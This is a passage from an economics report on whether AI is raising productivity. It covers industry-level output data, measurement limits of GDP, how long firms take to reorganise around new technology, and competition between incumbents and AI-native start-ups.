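Output depends more on how deeply people use AI than on any of these rates. More than 40 percent of US workers use AI at work, but only about 10 percent use it every day, according to surveys collected by Carollo and colleagues. Firms mostly confine it to a few functions, such as IT, marketing and human resources. Use in research and development is still relatively low, although models of explosive growth depend most on research. Unsurprisingly, nine in ten executives surveyed for *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years.

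### Twelve industries out of 64

On 5 November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour had grown at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter, above the forecast of 2.7 percent. The next day, Morgan Stanley's economists published a breakdown of productivity growth by industry. They divided official output by official employment for 64 industries, then sorted them into high, medium and low groups using an academic index of how exposed each industry's occupations are to AI.

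Output per employee rose by 2.4 percent in the year to the second quarter. The 12 industries with high AI exposure contributed 2.0 percentage points of that growth, and the other 52 contributed 0.4. The press calculated the widely quoted figure of 83 percent by dividing 2.0 by 2.4, as reported in 中金在线's *美国约83%的生产率增长来自12个高AI暴露行业 其余52个行业增长乏力甚至萎缩* (2026).

The twelve industries are a large part of the economy. Their output per employee rose by 7 to 8 percent and contributed 2.0 points of growth, which implies that they make up about 27 percent of the total. If growth had been even across industries, they would have contributed about 0.6 points. Elsewhere, output per employee grew by only about half a percent.

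| Industry | Output per employee, year to second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data processing and internet publishing | +27.0% |
| Securities and investments | +17.6% |
| Publishing, including software | about +9% |
| Computer systems design | about +9% |
| Hospitals | +0.3% |
| Construction | no change |
| Computer manufacturing | −1.1% |
| Legal services | −1.8% |
| Trucking | −11.4% |
| General merchandise retail | −11.8% |

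The high-exposure group's contribution has been growing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The uncomfortable truth about AI and the American worker*, describes an April edition of the analysis by the same team, led by Michael Gapen. In that edition, the most exposed quarter of industries contributed 0.7 points in 2024 and 1.7 in 2025. In the November edition, the high-exposure group contributed 1.4 points in the year to mid-2025 and 2.0 in the year to mid-2026. The two editions may not group industries identically, but both show an increase.

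The index measures what AI could do in an industry's occupations, not how much firms use it or what they gain, so this pattern doesn't establish that AI is making exposed workers more productive. The industries at the top of the table are also the ones that build, sell or trade the goods and assets behind the AI boom. If a data-processing company doubles its servers and rents them out with the same staff, its output per employee rises sharply even if no employee uses a chatbot. Economists call this capital deepening, and Morgan Stanley's team thinks it explains most of the growth. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, agrees, because total factor productivity has stagnated while output per hour has risen.

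Rising share prices could also explain part of the pattern, since they bring securities firms more business without any change in how the firms work. Productivity in trucking fell 11 percent, and AI is not a plausible cause, so forces unrelated to AI can evidently move an industry's figure by more than the 9 percent gain in software. The gains at the top of the table may therefore partly reflect such forces too. Legal services also became less productive, because employment rose while output stood still, even though AI can do much of the drafting and research.

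Productivity may have been growing faster all along in the industries more exposed to AI. In July, Soto and colleagues compared three groups of broad sectors and found higher productivity growth in the more exposed ones, but similar trends over time in all three. They suggest watching for a widening gap. Morgan Stanley's finer breakdown shows one, but it opened during the same two years in which spending on data centres rose sharply.

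The best evidence that AI affected these figures comes from employment. In April, Morgan Stanley found that jobs had grown at similar rates in all three groups. By November, employment in the high-exposure group was falling. 智通财经's *AI是引擎还是杀手？* (2026) reports that data-processing and software companies were cutting jobs faster while their output grew strongly, and that banks and mortgage lenders were also cutting jobs. Morgan Stanley's economists think AI probably caused both sets of cuts, but they attribute job losses in private education and company management to other causes. They also think that, overall, rising output raised productivity far more than job cuts did.

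Others disagree about the economy-wide data. In March 2026, Goldman Sachs still found no meaningful relationship between AI adoption and productivity across the whole economy, according to Fortune (2026). That same month, aleximas revised the assessment in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a regularly updated review, after a large upward revision to the official figures, and now sees signs of AI in them. Both judgements came before the strong third quarter.

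### How GDP could miss a takeoff

If AI developers produced 0.2 percent of GDP and doubled their output every year, they would add about 0.2 percentage points to growth in the first year, 0.4 in the second, 0.8 in the third and 1.6 in the fourth. The industry would then be 16 times its original size. Annual growth in output per employee slowed from 3.0 to 2.4 percent between the first and second quarters of 2026, so ordinary fluctuations would hide the contribution from at least the first two years.

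An intelligence explosion could be even harder to see in economic statistics, because AI companies do much of the crucial work for themselves. When a company uses its model to design the next one, there is no sale to put a price on the work. Statisticians count such research as investment, but they value it by the cost of salaries, computing and other inputs. If automated researchers get ten times as much done on the same budget, measured output doesn't change.

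Outside the laboratories, cheap AI can lower GDP for a while. Someone who drafts a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $500 takes $500 out of GDP until they spend the money on something else. Falling prices can also hide growth. If translation becomes 90 percent cheaper and customers buy five times as much, translators' revenue halves. A good price index would reveal the fivefold increase. But Soto and colleagues note that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue, so if the index misses part of the price fall, growth can look like decline.

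AI's contribution also tends to be hidden in other firms' output. When a bank buys an AI service, GDP rises only if the bank produces more or better services, and statisticians credit the gain to banking. They often don't record spending on training staff and reorganising work as investment. Soto and colleagues add that the effect of new equipment can be mistaken for that of better technology in the statistics. Much of the debate over Morgan Stanley's figures depends on that distinction.

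GDP rightly excludes imports. The Taiwanese and Korean chips in an American data centre count towards output in Taiwan and South Korea. World output would be a better measure of the boom than any one country's GDP, but it takes longer to compile.

GDP is therefore a poor early warning of an intelligence explosion, though it is still a good test of whether explosive growth has arrived. An economy growing 30 percent a year would grow about 2.2 percent a month, as much as rich countries usually grow in a year, and flaws in the price indices could not hide that for long.

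### Investment and prices as earlier signals

Signs of a large surge should appear before GDP rises, because investors gain by acting early. Anyone who expected AI to multiply output within a decade would want to own data centres, chip factories and power stations now. That would raise investment first, then the prices of scarce equipment and of shares in the companies that make it. Interest rates should rise too, since firms would want to borrow more and people who expected to be much richer would have less reason to save.

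Jessica and Jonathan Wachter have quantified this reasoning in work summarised by the Windfall Trust's *Brief #13*. They assume that technology companies keep building data centres until one more would earn no profit, and calculate that the AI sector's productivity must rise by 170 percent to justify the actual spending. GDP in 2030 would then be between 5 and 58 percentage points higher, depending on how much of the economy the sector comes to occupy (from 8 to 39 percent).

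The scale of today's investment therefore suggests that the companies expect large effects, but the implied effects range from a little below Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario to far above their "extreme" one. The calculation also assumes that the investors are right. Many investors in the telecom and fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s lost heavily even though the internet did spread, and the current boom is already larger as a share of GDP. Rising memory prices have the same weakness as evidence, because they show that demand has outrun supply, but the buyers could still be wrong.

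Forecasts suggest that the spending boom will slow. Morgan Stanley expects capital spending by the large cloud companies and their newer rivals to rise 75 percent, from $946 billion in 2026 to $1.66 trillion in 2027, but only 7 percent in 2028. An economy heading for explosive growth would probably need investment to keep accelerating.

If an explosion began inside AI companies, the earliest signal would come from those companies. Cunningham and colleagues' comparison of research productivity with model capability tests the feedback loop directly. Chip prices and GDP respond only once the explosion has created demand for something outside those companies.

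### Which growth models the data fit

Nearly every model predicts only a small effect on total output so far. In the earlier example of a fast and a slow sector, growth starts at about 5 percent whether the two are complements or substitutes, and the growth rates diverge only later. In Epoch AI's GATE model, investment surges years before output does. But the data count against any model in which output follows capability within months, since AI can now solve famous mathematical problems while output per hospital employee has barely changed.

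The current figures are also consistent with Acemoglu's low forecast of an extra 0.07 percentage points of productivity growth a year. But that is about a ninth of the slowdown that Morgan Stanley measured between two successive quarters, so the figures could neither confirm nor refute the forecast.

The concentration of growth in a few computer-based industries fits the expectation that AI changes cognitive work before physical work. It would also fit if AI had not yet changed how anyone works and the growth came from added servers. Distinguishing the two explanations would take evidence that industries exposed to AI keep growing faster than others after spending on equipment levels off, not just more quarters of the same breakdown.

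It is too early to tell whether weak links will hold growth back. The sign to watch, as in Nordhaus's tests, is whether the fast industries' share of spending rises or falls as AI services get cheaper. Today's figures mix that response with a rush to build capacity, which raises the share but may be temporary.

Korinek and colleagues' scenarios are easier to check because they all start with people doing about 1.4 percent of all work with AI in mid-2026, and then diverge quickly. That share would have to grow by about 35 percent a year to reach its 2030 level in the modest scenario, 85 percent in the substantial one and 140 percent in the extreme one. The share of US businesses using AI rose by 42 percent in the 11 months to early October. That is closest to the modest scenario, but the figure counts firms, and those already using AI could be using it for far more of their work. With a regular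 official measure of how many working hours involve AI, economists could tell the scenarios apart within a year or two.

Nothing in the data yet looks like the start of an industrial explosion, in which robots and factories would make more robots and factories. That would require building new factories, and US factory construction has just fallen by more than a fifth.

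## How long firms take to reorganise around a new technology

Many US businesses now use AI, but few of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen any effect on productivity. One likely reason is that firms gain little from a new technology until they change how people work.

Suppose an insurer takes ten days to settle a claim that needs two hours of a clerk's work. For the rest of the time, the claim waits for a repair estimate, another department or a manager's signature. AI that does the clerk's work in a minute saves two hours of pay, but the customer still waits almost ten days. To settle claims on the same day, the insurer has to move its records out of several old systems, let software approve small claims, retrain clerks to handle disputes, and take routine approvals away from managers. These changes depend on one another. The software can't approve a claim if it can't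 access the policy, and clerks have no time for disputes while they still process routine claims by hand.

Studies of single tasks miss most of the time firms take to reorganise, because nobody in them has to change a department. Participants are also often prompted and trained to use AI, as aleximas points out. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) examined 51 company cases and found that similar uses of the same technology took weeks at some firms and years at others. They attribute the difference entirely to the organisations. Case studies can't show what is typical, but the range suggests that the technology doesn't determine how long the process takes.

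### Forty years of factory electrification

The electric motor is the best-known example of such a delay. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used the electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. In 1899, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in US factories. Their share reached about half around 1920, and factory productivity did not surge until then.

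In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried power down to the machines. The shaft had to turn all day even if only one lathe was in use, and machines stood where the shaft could reach them. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts, which saved some fuel. The larger gain came from giving each machine its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order materials moved, put up cheaper single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

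Few owners would tear down a working factory to gain these advantages. David found that the new designs spread first in fast-growing industries, which were building new plants anyway. TFP growth in US manufacturing was about 5 percentage points a year higher in 1919–29 than in the previous decade, and he calculated that growth in electric motor capacity could account for about half the increase.

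Forty years overstates how long factories took to reorganise around electricity, because utilities also had to build power stations and lines, and electricity was too expensive for many factories until the 1910s. An office can start using an AI model the day it opens an account, so computers are a closer comparison. In a 1993 review of research on information technology, Erik Brynjolfsson reported that firms might need two to five years to benefit from their investments in it.

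### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains how reorganising around general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions, distorts productivity statistics. To use such a technology well, firms must invest in redesigned processes, training and new business models. These investments take time and money without producing immediate, measurable output, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026). Statisticians therefore record the spending but miss most of the assets it creates.

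Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each producing goods worth $100,000 a year. For two years, ten of them stop making goods and redesign the firm's work. Each year of redesign costs $1 million in lost sales and creates know-how worth $1 million, which adds $300,000 to sales in every later year.

| Year | Sales | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting new know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
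| 0 | $10.0 million | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | $9.0 million | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | $9.3 million | $93,000 | $103,000 |
| 3 | $10.6 million | $106,000 | $106,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10 percent in year 1 and jumps by 14 percent in year 3, while the fuller measure never falls and rises by about 3 percent in each of the last two years. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then climbs in a J shape. Statisticians would count the final gain as TFP growth because no recorded input explains it, but it is the return on $2 million of unrecorded investment.

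Official figures understate an economy's productivity growth while firms are increasing their investment in the know-how to use a new technology, and overstate it when the returns come in. Adjusting for the know-how connected with computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

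An AI-driven surge could begin with disappointing productivity data. But failed investments also lower productivity at first, so weak data alone are not evidence that a boom is coming.

### Early losses at US manufacturers

In the example above, the early loss is only a measurement error. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that US manufacturers seem to have suffered real losses too. Before chatbots became widespread, they worked with the Census Bureau to ask plants about technologies such as machine vision and AI-based maintenance. One dataset covers about 28,500 plants in 2021. The other covers about 55,000 firms in 2012 and 2017, and the researchers tracked those firms' growth until 2021.

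| Comparison | Difference for one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|
| Similar plants in 2021 | TFP 1.3% lower |
| Same firms, 2012 to 2017 | TFP 1.9% lower, sales 2.6% lower |
| Plants that adopted AI because they had the expertise | TFP 44% lower |
| Growth of surviving firms, 2017 to 2021 | Employment +0.8 points, sales +0.5, output per worker +0.3 |

The evidence for an early productivity loss is much stronger than the evidence for its size. The 44 percent figure comes from McElheran and colleagues' attempt to separate the effect of AI from other differences between plants, using managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise held them back. Plants without this barrier used only 0.08 standard deviations more AI than the rest, but their TFP was about 5 percent lower. Attributing that whole gap to AI and scaling it up to a full standard deviation gives 44 percent. If the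 managers' answers reflected anything else that affects productivity, even slightly, the scaling would produce a large error. The estimate also applies only to the roughly 3 percent of plants whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise.

The same method suggests that AI caused plants to hold more half-finished goods, acquire more robots and employ fewer people, as one would expect if they were rebuilding their production lines. The productivity losses were concentrated in plants more than 25 years old. Those plants also gave up established management practices, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making production targets widely known. McElheran and colleagues calculate that abandoning these practices could explain about half of the old plants' productivity loss. For example, a plant that installs software to predict breakdowns might stop asking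 operators which machines sound wrong, and so lose information that the software doesn't capture.

The later gains were small for the average firm. At 0.3 percentage points every four years, it would take more than two decades to make up a loss of 1.9 percent. Output per worker at younger businesses grew by about 2 percentage points more over the four years. The data don't show when losses turned into gains, because they don't record when each firm adopted AI. They also leave out firms that closed before 2021, which probably makes the recovery look better than it was. Syverson calls productivity one of the best predictors of whether a business survives, so some firms may close before their productivity recovers.

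### Organisation capital

The results for large companies are more encouraging. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the share of a firm's workers with AI skills, using 15 years of data on US public companies. Firms that invested more had faster productivity growth in recent years, but not in the decade before. Long (2026), in *Fact of the Week*, reports that when the share of AI workers grew one standard deviation faster, total factor productivity grew by an extra 7.5 percentage points between 2018 and 2024, and sales per worker by an extra 6.2 points.

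Babina and colleagues attribute the productivity gains to organisation capital, meaning lasting knowledge that belongs to a particular firm, such as its data systems, procedures and ways of making decisions. An engineer who turns a bank's scattered lending rules into one system for every branch builds much more organisation capital than one who speeds up a single report. Based on job descriptions, they classify 58 percent of AI jobs as building organisation capital, compared with 31 percent of other jobs. The productivity gains came mainly from the AI jobs that build it.

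Babina and colleagues report in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that the gains built up over several years and were especially strong at firms that began with little organisation capital. That fits the losses at old manufacturing plants, which had more established know-how to disrupt. AI may not explain all of the gains, because well-managed companies may both hire more AI workers and grow faster for other reasons. The researchers ruled out several alternatives, including earlier productivity trends, acquisitions and the pandemic, but they couldn't assign AI investment at random.

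### An experiment with 515 start-ups

In *Mapping AI into Production* (2026), Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning describe a randomised field experiment that tested whether firms fail to benefit from AI because they don't know where to use it. They call this the mapping problem. The 515 start-ups had a median team of four, according to Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI*, so they had very little to reorganise.

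All the start-ups joined an online training programme and received access to leading AI models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended general entrepreneurship workshops. *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, describes a field services start-up that went on to rebuild its dispatching, scheduling, bookkeeping and debt collection as a sequence of AI modules.

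| Outcome | Start-ups shown how others reorganised, relative to the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | +44% |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Likelihood of gaining paying customers | +18% |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside capital | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | no change |

Since both groups had the same tools and technical training, the extra uses must have come from the cases and the encouragement to apply them. The evidence on revenue is weaker. The largest gains were in the top tenth of start-ups, so the typical firm gained much less than the average. Kim and colleagues' preregistered plan, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (2025), also listed the number of AI uses as a primary outcome, but revenue and demand for capital as secondary ones. The 39.5 percent fall in demand for capital is a fall in how much investment founders expected to need.

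The experiment shows that firms can find new uses for AI within weeks if someone tells them where to look. A team of four can then change how it works in an afternoon, but a bank with 40,000 employees still has to reorganise its work around those uses.

Large organisations are using AI more. In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) analysed data from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for organisations. Among customers that had adopted it by June 2025, the amount of text it generated rose about fourfold by March 2026. Employees used it for tasks ranging from writing to legal work and data analysis. Early-career employees, who have the least authority to redesign a department, sent far more messages than senior ones. Chatterji and colleagues conclude that firms are still learning how to fit AI into their work.

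### Two thresholds, competence and coordination

How much firms need to reorganise also depends on which of AI's abilities improve. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, separate competence, which is skill at particular tasks, from coordination, which is the ability to work together without losing information or pursuing conflicting goals. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the difference with a formula for a firm's output per worker:

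output per worker = L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

Here m is the number of workers, human or AI, L is the team's competence and c is its average coordination. The middle term is the gain from dividing up the work, which levels off as the firm grows. When c is below one, the last term is the growing cost of keeping everyone in step. Output per worker is highest when

m = 1.75 ÷ (1 − c) − 1

The best size is 6 workers when c is 0.75, 34 when it is 0.95 and 174 when it is 0.99. L doesn't appear in this second formula, so as long as coordination stays the same, AI that is better at every task raises output without making larger firms more efficient.

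The competence threshold is the point at which AI is better than every person at every task. Below it, a team of people can outperform AI that is better than each of them alone. In the paper's example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, while writers have the opposite scores. Because the weaker skill limits what a person can finish, each has a competence of only 1.8 alone. A team with equal numbers of both averages 5 in each skill and has a competence of 5. AI that scored 4 at both tasks would outperform any of these people individually but lose to the team if it cost as much and coordinated no better. Comparing AI's test scores with those of individual workers is therefore a poor way to predict when firms will replace a department.

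When c is above the coordination threshold of 1, each added AI worker makes the others more productive, and a larger firm always produces more per worker. In the model, one giant AI firm then takes over almost all production in a very large market, even if its AI is only moderately good at each task. Firms that employ people can survive in smaller markets.

Current AI seems to be well below the coordination threshold. Imas and colleagues cite estimates by Ord in which doubling the number of AI agents on a task raises output by only about 40 to 60 percent, though the estimates leave out the value of finishing sooner. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in September 2026 that coordination between agents accounted for less than 10 percent of recent breakthroughs. On this view, existing firms will for now mostly change who does what without growing much larger. The sharpest effects so far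 have been on online freelance platforms, where people sell single tasks with little coordination. Earnings and the number of jobs there have both fallen.

The change could be sudden once AI crosses a threshold. In one simulation, Imas and colleagues hold AI's competence at 4 and slowly raise its coordination. All 12 human specialists keep their jobs until coordination reaches about 0.85, when firms run entirely by AI become cheaper and all 12 lose their jobs at once. A firm that waited until it was losing customers to begin a two-year reorganisation would be too late.

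The model assumes, however, that firms immediately take whatever form is most efficient, so it can predict which kind of firm would win but not how long the change would take. Imas and colleagues also say that regulation, competition among AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single giant firm from taking over.

### Could AI do the reorganising?

AI can help redesign the work it will do, which the electric motor could not. It can trace how a claim moves through an insurer, rewrite old software, transfer records and teach each employee a new role. The time saved depends on how much of a reorganisation is work of this kind. The figures below are illustrative, and assume that the stages happen one after another and that AI makes the first two ten times as fast.

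| Stage | Months today | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding uses and redesigning work | 12 | 1.2 |
| Moving data and rewriting software | 9 | 0.9 |
| Retraining staff and running trials | 6 | 6 |
| Renegotiating contracts and getting approvals | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 36 | 17.1 |

The reorganisation takes about half as long. If AI made the first two stages instant, it would still take 15 months.

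The start-up experiment suggests that AI could greatly shorten the first stage, because it could cheaply give any firm the kind of information that helped those start-ups. The manufacturers' survey suggests that such information would remove only some of the obstacles. When plant managers were asked what had prevented or delayed their use of AI, 28 percent said they saw no use for it and 12 percent mentioned a lack of expertise, but 43 percent named cost. Only 1 percent mentioned uncertainty about regulation, though the share would probably be higher in medicine or banking.

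Equipment delays reorganisation less with AI than it did with electricity, at least in offices. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues surveyed executives and found that the typical firm adopting AI adds little capital, because it mostly rents the technology. Equipment can cause a longer delay in factories. Suppose a paid-off production line costs $6 per unit to run, while a new automated one would cost $3 to run plus $4 to pay for the equipment. The owner keeps the old line until the full cost of the new one falls from $7 to below $6. Faster progress would bring that cost down sooner, but it could also lead owners to wait for next year's model.

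Contracts and regulation are harder to speed up. A five-year supply agreement signed in 2026 runs until 2031 unless both sides agree to change it, and the supplier will want something in return for agreeing. AI can prepare an application to a regulator overnight, but the regulator may still want a year of trial results.

Firms also need time to trust AI, partly because good judgement can be slow to prove. A bank that lets AI approve three-year loans won't know for up to three years how many borrowers repay. It can test the system on old loans first, but it has no repayment records for the applicants it rejected. Even if the AI proves reliable, managers have to be willing to hand over the decision, and a more capable model won't automatically make them willing. Buteau summarises a study of 199 start-up founders by Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning, who found that willingness to delegate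 mattered as much for AI use as beliefs about what the models could do.

An intelligence explosion could add a new delay, because the technology would keep changing while firms reorganised around it. In the J-curve example, know-how stays useful indefinitely. If better AI made each year's know-how worthless after one year of use, a firm that kept redesigning its work would stay at $93,000 per worker, below the $100,000 it earned before it started. It would do better to wait until progress slowed, or to build systems that let it switch AI models without redesigning everything else.

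In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI spreads through the economy in three and a half years. Many firms would have to reorganise in about the time that computers took to bring benefits. Firms that work mainly on computers and need few approvals could plausibly do this with AI's help. A hospital or a chemical plant would find it much harder, because most of the delays that would remain are outside its control.

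## Existing firms against new entrants when change is fast

Whether an existing firm can adapt in time depends on how quickly market prices fall compared with how long the firm needs to change. A firm that needs three years to reorganise can survive if its old business stays profitable that long, or if it can cover the losses until the new one is ready.

### How long a firm can last

Suppose a firm sells a product for $100 that costs $80 to make. Competitors who use AI bring the market price down by a fixed percentage each year, while the firm's own costs stay the same. Its profit disappears when the price reaches $80:

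years to break-even = ln(cost ÷ price) ÷ ln(1 − annual price fall)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The firm reaches break-even after 4.4 years if prices fall 5 percent a year, and after about five months if they fall 40 percent a year.

| Annual fall in price | Time to break-even | Profit earned by then, as a share of a year's starting sales | Time until the cash reserve runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
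| 5% | 4.4 years | 42% | 7.6 years |
| 10% | 2.1 years | 20% | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 1 year | 10% | 2.6 years |
| 40% | 5 months | 4% | 18 months |

The firm sells the same quantity throughout. It spends its profits on reorganising until falling prices bring it to break-even, then draws on a cash reserve worth 20 percent of its initial annual sales. When prices fall faster, the firm has less time and less money to reorganise. It earns ten times as much before break-even if prices fall 5 percent a year as it does if they fall 40 percent a year.

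The cost level a firm must reach to break even also keeps falling while it reorganises. In the earlier illustration, a reorganisation took 36 months, or 17 with AI's help. If prices fall 40 percent a year, the product sells for $48 after 17 months, so the firm must have cut its costs by 40 percent to break even. After 36 months, the price is $22 and the firm must have cut its costs by 73 percent. If prices fall 5 percent a year, the product still sells for $86 after 36 months, and the firm is profitable even if it has changed nothing.

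### Fast and slow sectors

Cheaper technology lowers the market price only if the firms using it have enough capacity to serve much of the market. If a driverless haulage company can carry only 2 percent of a country's freight, shippers still need the old firms for the other 98 percent, and freight rates stay close to the old firms' costs. A start-up selling AI translation, however, can rent more computing power and serve a large part of its market within months.

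Prices should therefore fall first and fastest in computer-based work, which AI is likely to change before physical work. In the earlier example, productivity grew by 50 percent a year in the fast sector and 1 percent in the slow one. If wages stay constant and competition passes every gain on to customers, prices fall by a third a year in the fast sector and by 1 percent in the slow one. If a firm's costs start at 80 percent of its price and stay the same, the price falls to the level of those costs in seven months in the fast sector and 22 years in the slow one.

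Firms in slow sectors face a different danger, which is that the wages they pay may rise. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations end up a third higher than without AI. If a care home's costs are 80 percent of its fees, and wages are three quarters of those costs, this increase would raise its costs to 100 percent of its fees and eliminate its profit, even with no new competitor. Every care home has to pay the higher wages, so fees will usually rise too. But a home whose fees are fixed by the government could fail even while demand for its services was growing.

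### Cash, debt and buying the technology

Because losses grow as prices keep falling, doubling a firm's cash reserve less than doubles how long it lasts. If prices fall 40 percent a year, the reserve in the table covers 13 months of losses, and one twice as large would cover 19.

Debt shortens the time existing firms have to adapt. 中财网's *AI重创软件股 650亿债务墙2028逼近* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites figures from Apollo's chief economist on leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already owe a lot. Yields on such loans to software companies rose from about 9 percent to more than 13 percent during 2026. About $65 billion of the loans fall due in 2028 and 2029, and around $45 billion of that is rated B− or lower. A software company with five profitable years left could still fail in 2028 if it can't refinance its loan.

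Renting AI can help an existing firm immediately. If it cuts the firm's costs from $80 to $60, the firm stays profitable for a year instead of five months when prices fall 40 percent a year, and for 10 years instead of 4.4 when they fall 5 percent a year. But rivals can rent the same AI, so prices may fall faster.

A firm can also buy an entrant that has already done the redesign. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2004) argue in *Mergers as Reallocation* that mergers spread new technology in much the same way as old firms closing and new ones opening. Their model predicts that waves of closures come before waves of mergers, and US data for 1890–1930 and 1970–2000 support this prediction. A takeover gives the buyer a working product and people who understand it, but the buyer still has to move its customers to the new product, retrain its staff and get approvals.

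Waiting makes it more expensive for an existing firm to buy a start-up. A company worth $10 billion can buy a $1 billion start-up by issuing new shares equal to a tenth of its existing ones. If it waits until its share price has halved, it must issue a fifth.

### What existing firms own that entrants need

In 1972 the British company EMI unveiled the first commercial CT scanner, which combines X-rays into cross-sections of the body. By the end of the decade EMI had lost the market to General Electric and others. The economist David Teece used this case in a 1986 article to explain why inventors often earn less than their imitators. General Electric already had the training, repair services and reputation that hospitals needed from a scanner supplier. Teece called these complementary assets. When an invention is easy to copy, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets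 that are hard to copy.

Several companies sell similar AI models, so a bank and a start-up can both rent a good one. By Teece's reasoning, how much each firm profits then depends on what else it owns. The entries in this table are judgements.

| Asset | How it protects an existing firm | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Switching supplier takes effort and carries risk | AI that compares offers and moves a customer's records |
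| Licences | Entrants must wait for approval | New rules, or an entrant that partners with a licence holder |
| Data | Records of rare cases help to improve AI | General models that do as well without them |
| Distribution | Sales staff, shops and contracts already exist | Customers who let an AI assistant choose |
| Physical assets | Entrants need years to build them | Cheap robots and faster construction |

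These assets mainly give existing firms more time. If licensing keeps entrants out for two years, prices start to fall two years later than they otherwise would. A firm in the 40 percent row then falls to break-even after 29 months instead of five, so it has time to complete a 17-month reorganisation.

In *Who Will Win as AI Rewrites Competitive Advantage?*, Nielsen, Khubchandani and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy BCG make a similar list. They distinguish stored data, which they think AI will make less valuable, from data that a business keeps generating. Visa, for example, processes more than 257 billion transactions a year and uses them to improve its fraud detection. The consultants also expect expertise and a large workforce to offer less protection than before, and think medium-sized firms are in the worst position, with legacy costs but too little scale. This is informed opinion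 from a firm that sells advice to large companies, and the paper includes little data to test it.

They also warn that an entrant may take a firm's profit without taking many of its sales. Suppose a manufacturer earns three quarters of its profit from maintenance contracts that make up a quarter of its sales. A start-up that predicts breakdowns could win those contracts and leave the manufacturer with most of its revenue but little profit, so market share would be a poor warning of the threat.

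### Why established firms respond badly

An existing firm has less to gain than an entrant from a new product that replaces the firm's old one. Suppose the firm earns $20 million a year from the old product and would earn $25 million from the new one, before running costs of $10 million a year. Switching would add $5 million a year, which is less than the running costs, so the firm keeps the old product. An entrant with no old product would gain the full $25 million, which more than covers those costs, so it goes ahead.

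That logic holds only while the existing firm believes it can keep the $20 million. Once an entrant is certain to take it, the existing firm should launch the new product too. Fear of undercutting its own sales is therefore a reason to delay, and the firm loses the most money by delaying when prices fall fast.

*Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope*, by Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, examines how IBM responded to the personal computer and Microsoft to the web browser. Both companies had the money and skill to compete, but according to the paper, their old and new businesses needed to use shared assets, such as the company's reputation and its dealings with customers, in conflicting ways. IBM's large customers expected slow, dependable support, while the personal computer market rewarded speed. A firm can avoid the conflict by running the new business separately, but then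 it gives up much of the advantage of its existing assets.

Some firms also fail to notice when the parts of a product start to work together differently. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, studied makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that position circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Several new generations of the machine used familiar components but connected them differently. Established firms had built their departments and routines around the old connections, so their engineers checked each component and missed the change. An insurer could make the same mistake if it gave each department an AI tool and failed to see that an entrant was using AI to settle claims without departments.

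Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, used data from the same industry to test two explanations for why established firms fail. The first, from economic theory, is that they invest too little in radical innovation because they have old profits to protect. The second, from organisational theory, is that they try and do it badly. She found that established firms did invest more than entrants in small improvements, as the economic theory predicts, but their research on radical innovations was also significantly less productive than the entrants'. If that holds for AI, a large budget won't be enough to save a firm that keeps its old organisation.

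Evidence from one specialised industry can't show how common this is. AI could also ease the organisational problem by helping firms redesign their work, but it would not reduce the conflict between protecting old profits and pursuing new ones.

### Start-ups built around AI

*AI-Native Firms* (Kim and Koning, 2026) describes entrants that organise around AI from the start. Kim and Koning studied start-ups that joined the accelerator Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, nearly 2,900 according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*. They then used PitchBook data to extend the comparison to tens of thousands of venture-backed US start-ups, and linked both groups to workforce records.

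| AI start-ups compared with other start-ups | Difference |
|---|---|
| Workers, Y Combinator sample | 25% fewer |
| Workers, PitchBook sample | 12% fewer |
| Share of engineers | 13% higher |
| Share of managers | about 15% lower |
| Share of entry-level workers | about 15% lower |
| Levels of seniority | half a level fewer |
| Valuation per employee, PitchBook sample | 76% higher |

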